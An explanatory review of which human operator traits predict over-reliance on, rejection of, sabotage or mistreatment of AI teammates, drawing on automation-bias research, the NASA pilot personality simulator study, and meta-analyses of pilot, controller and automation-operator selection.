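# Which human operator traits predict dangerous misuse or rejection of AI teammates

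## Four ways operators fail AI teammates, and how a selection test is judged

An AI teammate is an AI system that shares a task with people and acts partly on its own, such as a program that marks suspected bleeding on a head scan for a radiologist to confirm, or an air-defence system that proposes targets to a missile crew. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) defines a human-AI team as at least one person and at least one autonomous agent working towards a common goal. An operator is a person in such a team who can accept, change or reject what the system does. An overseer is an operator whose main duty is to check the system and step in when it errs. One person can do both jobs, like the radiologist in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its mistakes and reports the pattern to the people who maintain it.

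Airlines and armed forces have screened candidates for decades, hoping to keep out people whose character or abilities would break up a crew. Whether employers should screen AI operators in the same way is an open question. Schmutz and colleagues want more research on stable differences between people to inform selection. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, include testing people for bias before assigning them to a role among the measures employers control. But employers would need to decide what a test is meant to detect, because people who trust machines too much may have very little in common with people who would happily break one, and a questionnaire that identifies the first group could easily miss the second.

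### The four failures

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the attack on a misidentified track.

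Psychologists call the tendency behind such acts automation bias. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine (the Patriot case), and errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* looks like an error of omission. Lee and See (2004) recount in *Trust in Automation* that the ship's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Anyone testing for automation bias needs to distinguish the tendency from the act of over-reliance, because a biased operator may work for years with a system that happens to be right. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that one bad decision rarely proves bias, because an investigator usually needs many decisions by the same person to show it.

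Rejection is the opposite error, refusing AI output that is right. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought to the mill. Rejection tends to be less noticeable than over-reliance, but it can also kill people. In 1988 the AEGIS air-defence system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an ascending civilian airliner. The crew reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a bias against the automation. The case is ambiguous, though, because the crew, under extreme stress, seem to have misread the information rather than read it correctly and refused it.

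Less dramatic versions of both errors occur in ordinary computer use. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three wrongly. Participants could look anything up elsewhere. Some never questioned the chatbot, while others checked every answer. Yazan and colleagues count constant checking as under-reliance, which seems slightly too broad, because checking takes time but becomes rejection only when the person refuses a correct answer.

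Sabotage is deliberately damaging, misleading or undermining an AI system or its introduction. For example, an insurance clerk might enter false records so that the trial of a new claims system will fail. Mistreatment is cruel or abusive behaviour directed at an AI system or robot, as when a warehouse worker kicks a delivery robot for fun. It need not harm the work. Sabotage and mistreatment differ from the errors above because they are intentional, whereas most people who over-rely on an AI system or reject it are trying to do the job and judging badly. Intent can be hard to see from outside, since a clerk who ignores correct output out of honest doubt leaves the same log entries as one who ignores it to make the system look bad.

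### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the older research uses a different vocabulary. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes how people deal with automation in four terms. *Use* is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use, and it roughly matches rejection, although it also includes operators who just leave the machine switched off. *Abuse* is when designers automate functions, and managers install the result, without due regard for how people will perform afterwards, so that operators are left with whatever tasks the designers did not automate.

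Two of these words now mislead. In current discussion of AI, "misuse" usually means using a system to do harm, such as writing malware. "Abuse" in the 1997 sense means careless deployment by designers and managers, not cruelty to machines. None of the four words covers an operator who harms a system on purpose, so research on sabotage and mistreatment has had to come from elsewhere.

Abuse matters for screening because Parasuraman and Riley argued that it promotes both misuse and disuse, so an operator's failure can start with somebody else's decision. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode for Patriot crews, and critics said their training drilled them by rote and neglected judgement. The Navy's AEGIS can do very similar things, but the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar track. Choosing Patriot crews with a different temperament would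 not have changed the default mode or the rote drills.

Parasuraman and Riley also warned that large individual differences, along with interactions between trust, workload and risk, make it difficult to predict who will use automation and how. A selection test needs large differences between people to work, but if each difference matters only under certain workloads or risks, a single score taken before hiring won't predict much. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the observation that operators often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them. Screening for only one of these errors would miss a common problem.

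### Why a guard against one failure can promote another

It could also make the other error worse. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe the overseer's work using signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates two things that people conflate when they call an overseer "careful". Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong output from right output. Response bias is how readily the person calls an output wrong.

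Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an AI system produces 90 right outputs and 10 wrong ones. How wrong an output looks to the operator varies along a bell curve, and wrong outputs look worse than right ones by 1.5 standard deviations on average. A trusting operator rejects only outputs that look at least as bad as the average wrong one, and so catches 5 of the 10 errors and throws out about 6 of the 90 good outputs. A suspicious operator is equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones but sets the threshold one standard deviation lower, and so catches about 8 errors and throws out about 28 good outputs.

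So the suspicious operator catches three more errors but wrongly rejects 22 more good outputs. That may well be worthwhile if a missed error is a missed brain haemorrhage, but it may not be if each wrong rejection delays treatment for a patient whom the system had assessed correctly. A trait that raises sensitivity would reduce both kinds of error, while one that only moves the threshold reduces one kind and increases the other. An employer who counts only the accepted mistakes will overlook the extra wrong rejections and see such a shift as an improvement.

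Laux and Ruschemeier find the same lopsidedness in law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias it names. These duties do not begin to apply until December 2027. They warn that measures against this one bias may push overseers into discounting good output, which harms the organisation and the people its decisions affect. They allow that lawmakers may have preferred this, accepting some human error to preserve human autonomy. An employer who screens out trusting people makes the same choice, perhaps without noticing.

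Any trade-off is harder to calculate for the deliberate failures, but examples are easy to imagine. A person who treats the machine as courteously as a colleague probably won't mistreat it, but may also be slow to contradict it. Obedient employees seldom sabotage anything, but some will press "confirm" whenever the screen prompts them to. These are guesses that only data on actual operators could settle.

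### Traits, states and skills

A trait is a stable way in which people differ. The standard description of personality uses five broad traits, known as the Big Five, which psychologists derived from the way people's descriptions of themselves and others cluster together:

- Openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas.
- Conscientiousness is diligence, orderliness and self-control.
- Extraversion is sociability, energy and assertiveness.
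- Agreeableness is the inclination to cooperate and to sympathise.
- Neuroticism is a readiness to feel anxious, angry or low. Some questionnaires score its opposite and call it emotional stability.

Each Big Five trait is a scale on which most people fall near the middle, so the Big Five do not sort people into types. Stable abilities also count as traits, including working memory, the capacity to hold and work with information for a short time. Working memory is not one of the Big Five, and psychologists measure it with tasks that have right answers, whereas personality scores rest mostly on self-reports.

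A state, such as tiredness or the stress aboard the *Vincennes*, is temporary. A skill is something a person learns, such as knowing where a particular system tends to go wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier's list of suspected causes of automation bias includes a state (tiredness), a trait (conscientiousness) and training, which builds skill. It also includes workload, interface design, accountability for the outcome and the social environment, none of which belongs to the person. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better rosters deal with tiredness, and instruction deals with ignorance. Testing candidates before hiring can deal with a trait, provided that the test measures the trait and not a passing mood.

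Operator traits can also affect only some of the conditions for effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight works only if the relevant information reaches the overseer, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some intervention must be feasible in the time left. Personality and ability might affect noticing, interpretation and willingness, but they can't help an overseer who never receives the warning or has no power to stop the system.

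### Criterion, validity coefficient and base rate

The criterion is the later behaviour that a selection test is meant to predict. For an AI overseer, it might be the share of wrong outputs the person accepts or the share of right ones they refuse. A supervisor's rating is easier to collect, but it may mostly reflect how pleasant the person is to work with. A test is valid only for a particular criterion, so a questionnaire could predict training grades well but be useless for predicting who will accept a wrong diagnosis.

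Sometimes people disagree about which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider counts a result as unfair if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. If ten women and ten men apply and the tool invites three women and four men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's rule. Yet an employer might reasonably consider a difference of one person fair. An overseer who accepts the list has then over-relied on the tool by the provider's standard but not by the employer's, and no selection test can predict a criterion that shifts like this.

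The validity coefficient, *r*, is the correlation between the test score and the criterion, and ranges from −1 to 1. At 0 the score does not help in a linear prediction of the behaviour, and at 1 it predicts the behaviour perfectly. A negative coefficient is as useful as a positive one of the same size, since the employer can prefer low scorers. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in performance associated with the score, which is 4% for an *r* of 0.20 and 25% for an *r* of 0.50. In a sample of several thousand people, an *r* of 0.05 will usually be statistically significant, but it is still a poor reason to refuse anyone a job.

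The base rate is the share of people in a group who would show the behaviour if nobody were screened. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on designers who ignored base rates when they traded false alarms against missed events, which led to so many false alarms that operators stopped heeding them. A selection test can go wrong in the same way, because when the behaviour is rare, most of the people flagged by even a decent test would never have shown it.

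### What a coefficient is worth

Coefficients are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into people. Suppose an employer ranks candidates by test score and splits them at the median, then does the same with their later performance. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the share of the upper test half who perform above the median is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The proof is short. Call the test score *X*, measured from its average in standard deviations, and write performance as *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)·*Z*, where *Z* stands for everything that the test misses. Plot every candidate as a point with coordinates *X* and *Z*. Because *X* and *Z* are independent and equally spread, the points scatter evenly in all directions around the centre. Candidates in the upper test half occupy half of the circle, an angle of π. Those among them who also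 perform above the median occupy a wedge of π/2 + arcsin(*r*), and dividing the wedge by π gives the formula.

| Validity coefficient (*r*) | Upper test half who perform above the median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 in 100 |
| 0.10 | 53 in 100 |
| 0.20 | 56 in 100 |
| 0.30 | 60 in 100 |
| 0.40 | 63 in 100 |
| 0.50 | 67 in 100 |

If an employer gives 200 candidates a test with an *r* of 0.20 and accepts the 100 with the highest scores, about 56 of those accepted will perform above the median, compared with 50 if the employer had chosen at random. About 44 of the 100 rejected candidates would also have performed above the median. With an *r* of 0.50, about 67 of those accepted will perform above the median, but the employer will still reject about 33 candidates who would have done so.

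An employer with many applicants can be more selective. Taking only the top tenth on a test with an *r* of 0.20 raises the share of above-median performers to about 64 in 100. But this means rejecting nine candidates in ten, and about 48 in every 100 of those rejected would also have been above-median performers. That may be acceptable for an airline with many applicants and an expensive training course. It is harder to justify to a working radiologist who is about to lose the right to oversee a diagnostic tool.

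## What pilot selection found about personality and crew breakdown

By 1978, airlines had long selected pilots almost entirely for technical skill. That year an airliner ran out of fuel while its crew was preoccupied with a minor mechanical fault. The crew could fly the aircraft well, but US accident investigators blamed a breakdown in cockpit management and teamwork. In 1979 NASA and the industry held a workshop on the problem. Airlines then began to teach cockpit resource management, now usually called crew resource management, in which crews learn to brief one another, question decisions and share the work.

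Training can only help so much if some people harm a crew regardless of what they are taught. Since the 1940s, psychologists had tried to predict pilots' performance from personality, mostly without success. In *Personality Factors in Flight Operations*, Chidester, Kanki and colleagues (1990) suspected that these attempts had failed because nearly all of them tried to predict who would finish flying school. The NASA team instead watched experienced airline crews deal with emergencies.

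### Sorting captains into three profiles

The pilots first filled in questionnaires that scored them on ten scales. Most of the scales were based on instrumentality, which is a person's drive towards goals and independence, or expressivity, which is warmth and sensitivity towards other people. The questionnaires separately measured negative forms of both traits, such as arrogance, nagging and servility.

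Chidester had already used cluster analysis on earlier samples of pilots. This is a statistical method that treats each person as a point, with one coordinate for each scale, and gathers points that lie close together into groups. It will find groups even among people who vary smoothly, so one set of clusters proves little, but three similar clusters turned up in several samples of pilots. For the simulator study the team turned them into a sorting rule, which compared each captain with the median scores of more than 400 airline pilots:

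- Driven and warm captains scored above the median on at least three of four scales: instrumentality, expressivity, mastery (a taste for difficult tasks) and work (a desire to work hard).
- Aggressive captains scored above the median on arrogance and on verbal aggressiveness, and below it on expressivity.
- Low-drive captains scored above the median on a scale of servile, unassertive traits, and below it on at least three of five scales, among them instrumentality, mastery and work.

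The official names were "positive instrumental-expressive", "negative instrumental" and "negative expressive". In talks and interviews the researchers preferred "right stuff", "wrong stuff" and "no stuff", after Tom Wolfe's book about test pilots.

Some of the usual descriptions of these captains don't fit the scores very well. The aggressive captains scored higher than the low-drive captains on verbal aggressiveness, the scale that covers complaining and nagging (6.40 against 5.28), although Chidester and colleagues describe the low-drive captains as complainers. The driven and warm captains were the most competitive, although the same researchers use that word for the aggressive captains. The low-drive captains lacked drive and assertiveness, but they were nearly as warm as the driven and warm captains, scoring 23.72 on expressivity against 24.18. The aggressive captains scored only 19.20.

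### Five flights in a simulator

Twenty-three crews of three took part, each with a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer. All 69 people flew the Boeing 727 for the same large US airline and had already taken a course in crew coordination. The researchers chose the captains by profile and assigned the other two crew members at random, so any consistent difference between the groups would probably come from the captain.

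Each crew flew five flights over a day and a half in a full-motion 727 simulator, with a former controller on the radio and recorded chatter from other aircraft in the background. The first, second and fourth flights were routine. The team designed the third and fifth to present problems that no checklist would fully solve and no single person could comfortably handle.

On the third flight, from Sacramento to Los Angeles, the tail trim ran by itself and jammed in a nose-down position. That disabled the autopilot, and whoever was flying had to pull back on the controls until landing. Then a light warned of low oil pressure in one engine. The captain could idle the engine or shut it down, but shutting it down would also mean losing a generator, and another generator had already had problems.

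The fifth flight went back to Sacramento in fog. Crews who tried to land couldn't see the runway, and as they climbed away a leak drained one of the hydraulic systems. They had to choose between several airports to divert to in poor weather, and crank the landing gear down by hand. San Francisco had a much longer runway and better weather than San Jose, the alternate in the flight plan. On the approach, the flaps came down unevenly, and crews had to work out a landing speed that wasn't in any manual.

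A retired captain with 30,750 flying hours sat behind the crew and rated it on a five-point scale after each flight. He did not know the personality profile of the crew's captain.

| Flight | Driven and warm captain | Aggressive captain | Low-drive captain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (routine) | 3.85 | 3.40 | 3.23 |
| 2 (routine) | 3.88 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| 3 (hard) | 3.95 | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| 4 (routine) | 4.37 | 3.79 | 3.12 |
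| 5 (hard) | 4.22 | 3.98 | 2.90 |

The groups differed by a statistically significant amount only on the two hard flights. On the first, the crews of aggressive captains and of low-drive captains were both about a point behind the best group. On the second, the aggressive captains' crews had almost caught up, while the low-drive captains' crews had not improved.

The team also counted errors on the hard flights. Two people reviewed the videotapes and recorded an error only if both agreed it had happened. The retired captain then removed 85 of the 998 errors because he considered them reasonable choices. The rest ranged from missed callouts to running the wrong emergency checklist. Crews under low-drive captains made 23.2 errors a day, compared with 17.7 under captains who were both driven and warm and 18.3 under aggressive captains.

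That is a large effect for a personality measure. The captain's profile accounts for about 29% of the variation in errors between crews, or about 21% after a standard correction for small samples, calculated from the test statistic that Chidester and colleagues report (an *F* of 4.03 with 2 and 20 degrees of freedom). The corrected figure would correspond to a validity coefficient of roughly 0.46. The effect among ordinary captains is probably a good deal smaller, because the researchers deliberately left out captains who fitted none of the three profiles, and comparing only clear cases exaggerates a trait's effect.

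Personality made no difference to how accurately the crews held their speed and path on the final approach, a task that depends mostly on one pilot's handling of the controls.

### Why the aggressive captains' crews recovered

Chidester and colleagues considered three explanations. The captains might have softened, the junior officers might have adapted to them, or the fifth flight might have called for a different kind of leadership. They thought the second most likely. Airline crews often meet for the first time just before a trip, and the juniors wait to see how the captain wants things done. An aggressive captain doesn't invite questions early on, as a warm one does, but by the second day the juniors know what to expect. Perhaps the low-drive captains never gave their crews anything definite to adapt to.

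The problem with this account is that only the ratings show a recovery. Overall, the aggressive captains' crews made about as few errors as the best crews, and the gap did not change significantly from the first hard flight to the second. Chidester and colleagues reply that bad coordination can exist for some time before it produces a mistake, and that an experienced observer notices it first. That is reasonable, but the observer may instead have marked the crew down on the first day because he disliked what he heard. He didn't know the captain's profile, but he could hear the captain being rude, and he may have become used to it after a day and a half in the same cockpit.

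In this study, the crews that did worst on both measures had captains whom few people would have complained about. An airline screening captains for teamwork would probably notice the abrasive ones but could miss these.

The explanation also affects how much carries over to AI teammates. Aggressive captains seem to do harm largely by making junior officers reluctant to speak, but a warning system sounds the same alarm whoever the captain is. This problem may therefore be smaller when the teammate is software, although it remains wherever a human colleague has to pass the warning on. The captain might still ignore the alarm, but the 727 crews provide no evidence on that. In *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?*, Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) suggested that the computer in newer aircraft might become an "electronic crewmember", and that how pilots related to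 it, and perhaps their personalities, might affect how well they performed, but they did not yet have results on this.

### How far to trust one simulator study

The three profiles averaged fewer than eight crews each, 23 in total, so one or two unusual captains could have noticeably changed a group's score.

The participants were also volunteers. Of the airline's 394 pilots and flight engineers at the base, 69 (18%) took part in the simulator study, giving up two consecutive days off. People who dislike working with others may well have chosen not to volunteer. If so, the study probably missed the worst cases, and the effect among all captains could be larger than it appears.

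Safety rules also allowed only one observer in the cab, so nobody could check whether a second expert would have given similar ratings. Chidester and colleagues admit this weakness and say that they preferred one very experienced pilot on the spot to several people watching a video. The error counts offer some protection because two other people produced them. They support the finding about low-drive captains, but not the finding that aggressive captains' crews start badly.

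Press coverage made stronger claims than the final data supported. *'Wrong Stuff' Pilots Hurt Crew Capability* (Los Angeles Times, 1988), published when 19 crews had flown, quoted Helmreich as saying that arrogant captains produce a "flight crew that performs badly and extremely poorly in a crisis". The article did mention that such crews improved with time. In the finished study, these crews handled the second crisis nearly as well as the others, at least in the observer's opinion.

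Researchers have found the same profiles in other groups, including military pilots and astronaut applicants. This shows that the questionnaires sort people consistently, but not that the profiles predict how a crew will perform. For that, an employer would be relying on a single simulator experiment with 23 captains, which nobody seems to have repeated with new crews.

### Who gained from crew training

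There would be less reason to screen out low-drive and aggressive captains if training could correct their behaviour. A 1991 study by Chidester, Helmreich, Gregorich and Geis, summarised in *Consistency of the Relations of Cognitive Ability and Personality Traits* (Carretta, Teachout and colleagues, 2014), examined crew coordination training in two samples of military pilots. The three profiles appeared in both samples, and a pilot's profile predicted how their attitudes changed after the course.

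The people who needed the training least probably gained the most from it. In earlier work by Chidester, pilots who were both driven and warm showed the most positive change, which lasted for up to six months. Helmreich and colleagues found much the same pattern among 882 members of the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command, and concluded that the training might, at least initially, most help people whose personalities already suited it. In one of the other two personality groups, average attitudes towards the captain's responsibilities got worse.

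Helmreich and colleagues call this a boomerang effect. They gave the same questionnaire before and after the course and counted the people whose answers moved the wrong way. On attitudes to communication, 10.9% of the Air Force sample did so, compared with 2.8% of 1,371 people at an airline. On recognising the effects of stress, the figures were 16.8% and 14.9%. They suggest that people who lack the skills the course praises may feel threatened and hold their existing attitudes more firmly. The consultant Jerry Dibble offers another explanation in *Building a Team*, a 2024 opinion piece. He says many people in business aviation become oppositional when an outsider instructs them. He bases this on a commercial personality test given to about 350 of them, which is weak evidence about what happens in a course.

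Some of the boomerangs may be noise, because people who answer a questionnaire twice give slightly different answers, and some of those answers will shift the wrong way by chance. To find out how many, researchers would need a comparison group that took no course. The Flight Safety Foundation (1995) quotes Härtel and Härtel, who complained that the studies of this training "lacked randomization or experimental control". Still, the boomerangers also rated the course less useful and expected to change their behaviour less, which suggests many of them really did reject it.

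The instructors mattered too. At one organisation, many simulator instructors held attitudes that conflicted with what the classroom course taught, and crews who had taken the course received lower ratings than crews who had not. An airline with that problem could screen its captains carefully and still have poor teamwork.

### What hundreds of selection studies add up to

The NASA result looks strong partly because it is so unlike the rest of the literature. Most studies of pilot selection measure how well a test given before flying school predicts who will complete it. Carretta and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which average results across many such studies. Hunter and Burke (1994) found an average correlation of .10 between personality measures and success in flying training, and Martinussen (1996) found .14. Campbell, Castaneda and Pulos (2010) combined 26 studies and found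 correlations of −.15 for neuroticism, .13 for extraversion and −.11 for anxiety, which is one part of neuroticism.

Ability tests did better. In Martinussen's analysis, cognitive tests averaged about .24, and indexes that combined several tests averaged about .37. In data on 9,641 US Air Force trainees, Carretta and colleagues found that cognitive ability was the best predictor of training performance at several bases over 14 years.

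These studies usually record whether trainees pass or fail, so the coefficients can be converted into pass rates. The table assumes that four in five trainees pass the course and splits them at the median test score.

| Measure | *r* | Passes per 100 in the better-scoring half | Passes per 100 in the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality (Hunter and Burke) | .10 | 83 | 77 |
| Extraversion (Campbell and colleagues) | .13 | 84 | 76 |
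| Neuroticism (Campbell and colleagues) | −.15 | 85 | 75 |
| Cognitive tests (Martinussen) | .24 | 88 | 72 |
| Combined indexes (Martinussen) | .37 | 92 | 68 |

Even the neuroticism figure could be useful to an air force. Carretta and Ree (2000), in *Pilot Selection Methods*, cite estimates from the late 1980s that each trainee who failed cost the US Air Force $50,000 to $80,000. If it took only the calmer half of its candidates, it would avoid about five failures and save $250,000 to $400,000 for every 100 trainees, but three-quarters of the candidates it turned away would have passed. The Air Force doesn't use personality tests to choose its pilots. It gives the tests before training so that doctors have a baseline if a pilot later falls ill and wants to return to flying.

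Air traffic controllers may be a better comparison for AI overseers, since their job is to watch a system and step in. *A meta-analysis on air traffic controllers selection* pooled 51 studies with 65,839 people and found a correlation of .37 between cognitive measures and success in training. Working memory and work samples were among the stronger predictors.

There is less evidence about flying itself. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 93 studies of pilots' mental abilities, and only 31 reported a numerical link between those abilities and flight performance.

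### Range restriction

Campbell and colleagues also give a corrected figure for neuroticism of −.25, compared with −.15 uncorrected. Much of the argument about whether personality tests are useful depends on which figure one accepts.

The main reason for the correction is range restriction. Researchers can only follow people who enter training, and those people have already passed medical examinations, interviews and academic requirements. Many anxious people will never have applied. *Personality Trends in the Pilot Population* (Chaparro, Carroll and Malmquist, 2020) found that pilots scored lower on neuroticism than the general population in 17 of 19 studies, and higher in none. If nearly everyone in the sample is calm, differences in calmness can't explain much about who fails.

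The correction works as follows. Suppose that performance rises with the test score along a straight line, with the same scatter around the line at every score. Removing low scorers leaves the line and the scatter alone but shortens the stretch of line that researchers can see, so the scatter looks larger by comparison. If *r* is the correlation among the people who got in, and *k* is how many times wider the scores spread among all applicants, the correlation among all applicants is

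*kr* / √(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²)

With an *r* of .15 and applicants whose scores spread 1.67 times as widely as those of trainees, the result is about .25. (Campbell and colleagues also corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires, so their own sum was different.)

The appropriate figure depends on who is taking the test. An employer who recruits from the general public might hope for a figure closer to the corrected one. An employer who wants to test radiologists already in post should probably expect the smaller one, because those radiologists have already been filtered by medical school and hospital work. Neither employer should count on the part of the correction that deals with unreliability, because it estimates how well a perfect questionnaire, which no employer has, would predict.

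Air forces select heavily on intelligence, so range restriction also lowers the coefficients for cognitive tests, quite possibly by more than it lowers those for personality. It therefore doesn't explain why personality predicts less well than ability.

Selection doesn't completely remove personality differences. *Personality traits shape how pilots react to simulated in-flight crises* (PsyPost) describes a recent simulator study of professional pilots who had all been through the industry's selection process. Pilots more prone to anxiety still reported more stress when something went wrong, and flying hours were not significantly related to reported stress. But a pilot who reports more stress may still fly well.

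### Why finishing flying school says little about teamwork

The meta-analyses and the NASA study may not disagree, because they measured different behaviour. A student pilot has to learn procedures and control an aircraft under an instructor's supervision, but doesn't command anyone. Someone could excel at this and still become a captain whom no first officer dares to correct.

Measuring performance too early may also hide the effect of personality. Chidester and colleagues cite 1986 work by Helmreich, Sawin and Carsrud, who found that personality affected performance much less during training and shortly afterwards than it did later. People tend to behave well while they are being evaluated. An employer that assessed newly hired people overseeing AI after three months might conclude that personality was irrelevant, then see its effects in the second year.

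A pass-or-fail outcome also loses information, because someone who barely passes counts the same as the best student in the class. When four in five people pass, this alone shrinks a correlation by about 30%.

Performance measures from later in a pilot's career are often no better. Pilots very rarely fail their routine checks. Helmreich and colleagues asked check pilots at one organisation to rate crews from 1 to 5 and found that more than 60% of crews got a 3 and 31% a 4, while almost none got a 1 or a 5. One check pilot gave all 32 of his crews a 3, so no test could have correlated with his ratings. Check pilots with more thorough rating training used the whole scale, so the problem was how raters were prepared, not the idea of rating teamwork.

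### Hazardous attitudes

The US Federal Aviation Administration teaches student pilots to recognise and correct five hazardous attitudes in themselves: resentment of authority, impulsiveness, a belief that accidents happen to other people, a need to show off, and resignation. Because pilots are expected to correct them, these attitudes are closer to habits than traits, which makes them an odd basis for rejecting anyone before training.

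In Helmreich's questionnaire on cockpit management, crew members at several organisations underestimated how badly stress would affect them, which resembles the belief in one's own invulnerability. Courses that dealt with stress significantly changed these answers.

Helmreich and colleagues report that the same questionnaire correctly classified more than 90% of the crew members whom trained check pilots had rated as effective or ineffective cockpit managers. However, it may do much less well with the average people in between, who make up most of any group of applicants. Pilots in the research programme also answered under secret code numbers, whereas an applicant whose job depended on the answers would have a reason to claim that he welcomes criticism from his juniors.

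### Crews that cannot leave

European airlines and air forces have used personality tests more than those in the United States and Britain. By 2000, according to Carretta and Ree, Europeans were already arguing about whether to require a psychological assessment for a pilot's licence. This debate became far more urgent after the Germanwings crash of 2015. But the case for testing personality ought to be strongest for crews who have to live together.

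Chidester and colleagues found that crews with aggressive captains coped during a simulator exercise lasting a day and a half. But they expected the irritability to wear people down over weeks or months, and were particularly concerned about submarines, ships and space stations. The exercise was too short to test that prediction.

*Personality characteristics and trait clusters in final stage astronaut selection* (2004) covers 259 finalists who took NASA's personality questionnaires between 1989 and 1995. All three profiles appeared among them, including the supposed "wrong stuff." The 63 finalists NASA chose did not differ in personality from the 196 it turned down, so the selectors did not pick by profile. The paper doesn't show whether they should have, because it does not compare how the astronauts behaved in orbit.

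A review of research on space crews at Encyclopedia.pub grades the evidence that selection improves teamwork. It gives higher grades to studies of ordinary teams on the ground, including the work on the "right stuff" profile. It gives a lower grade to the only study it lists from settings that resemble a space mission, which links patience, emotional control and social compatibility with teamwork. The evidence is therefore weakest where a bad choice would be hardest to undo. A space station crew has to live with a difficult colleague for months, which can justify rejecting candidates on fairly thin evidence. An employer can usually move someone who oversees an AI to other work within a day or two, so rejecting candidates on such evidence is much harder to justify.

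## What automated jobs demand, and how to score reliance on AI

A captain's effect on two junior officers is weak evidence of how that captain would work with software. The US Air Force wanted better evidence because it expected airmen to supervise more drones and other largely automatic systems, and its entrance tests might miss some of the abilities they would need. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues reviewed the research for the Air Force Research Laboratory and pooled the results in a meta-analysis, *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (2020).

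### How a trait could affect an outcome

As automation takes over manual work, people do more monitoring, watching for rare and unpredictable events over long periods. They also multitask more, because someone who used to fly one aircraft may now supervise several. Brady and colleagues expect future systems to make fewer but more complicated errors. An overseer would then wait longer for each error and find it harder to understand.

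In this model of performance, an operator's traits affect states such as stress, boredom or trust. Those states affect behaviour, such as how often the operator checks a display, and behaviour affects the outcome. Working conditions can strengthen or weaken each of these effects.

An anxious person supervising four drones might become tense when two need attention at once and forget to check a third, which then strays into closed airspace. With only one drone to supervise, the same person might never become tense, and a test of anxiety would predict very little about performance. Brady and colleagues therefore want to know how a trait affects performance as well as whether it does. A correlation found in today's simulators may not hold for future systems, but an air force that knows the reason for it can at least guess whether it will.

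The model is hard to use for selecting operators, though. Brady and colleagues suggest that states may predict performance better than traits do, but an employer can't measure in an interview how bored an applicant will be on a night shift months later.

### Which abilities and traits predicted performance

For the main analysis, the team looked for studies in which people did a task with help from automation, leaving out those in which people simply steered a drone by remote control. Many of the original researchers had not been interested in personality and never published the correlations, so the team calculated some from other statistics and got others from the researchers. It then averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight.

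The last column of the table uses the formula from the first section. For neuroticism, the better half means the calmer half.

| Characteristic | Average correlation with performance | Above-median performers per 100 in the better half |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial ability | .52 | 67 |
| Working memory | .43 | 64 |
| Attentional control (self-reported) | .33 | 61 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | 58 |
| Neuroticism | −.17 | 55 |
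| Agreeableness | .15 | 55 |

Spatial ability, the skill of picturing how objects look when they turn or move, came out highest, but that may depend heavily on the tasks studied. Research on automation often uses simulated drones and ground robots, whose operators have to spot targets in images and edit routes on a map. A radiologist might need the same ability, but someone who checks an AI system's decisions on insurance claims probably doesn't.

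Working memory is a safer choice for most jobs, since almost any overseer has to keep several pieces of information in mind. It predicted performance on monitoring tasks (.31) and multitasking tasks (.27) in studies that mostly didn't involve automation. Brady and colleagues think it might be especially useful for selection and that the US military probably already has suitable tests.

Attentional control is the ability to focus on one thing and switch to another when necessary. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their own, so a job applicant could easily exaggerate.

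The figure for conscientiousness is higher than any uncorrected personality figure from pilot training, but it is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from .08 to .42. At the bottom of that range, 53 of every 100 applicants in the more conscientious half would perform above the median, hardly better than the 50 expected by chance, and at the top 64 would. The interval for extraversion runs from −.44 to .36, so extraverts might be much worse at this work or much better.

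The intervals are wide because there was little research to pool. The first study of the Big Five and automation, *Individual Differences in Response to Automation*, did not appear until 2011. In it, Szalma and Taylor gave 161 college students automation that was either 75% or 95% reliable.

The personality figures may also be too low. Researchers on automation often use very short questionnaires, such as one that covers all five traits in ten questions, and many never check whether the answers are consistent. Noisy measurement shrinks correlations. An employer could partly correct this with a longer questionnaire.

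### How the task changes the answer

Conscientiousness correlates .19 with performance on monitoring tasks but −.07 with performance on multitasking tasks. The negative correlation is small, but it was negative in every study Brady and colleagues found. Conscientious people may keep watching a quiet screen after others give up, but become absorbed in the details of one task when four need attention. Some also prefer to do the work themselves rather than leave it to the machine.

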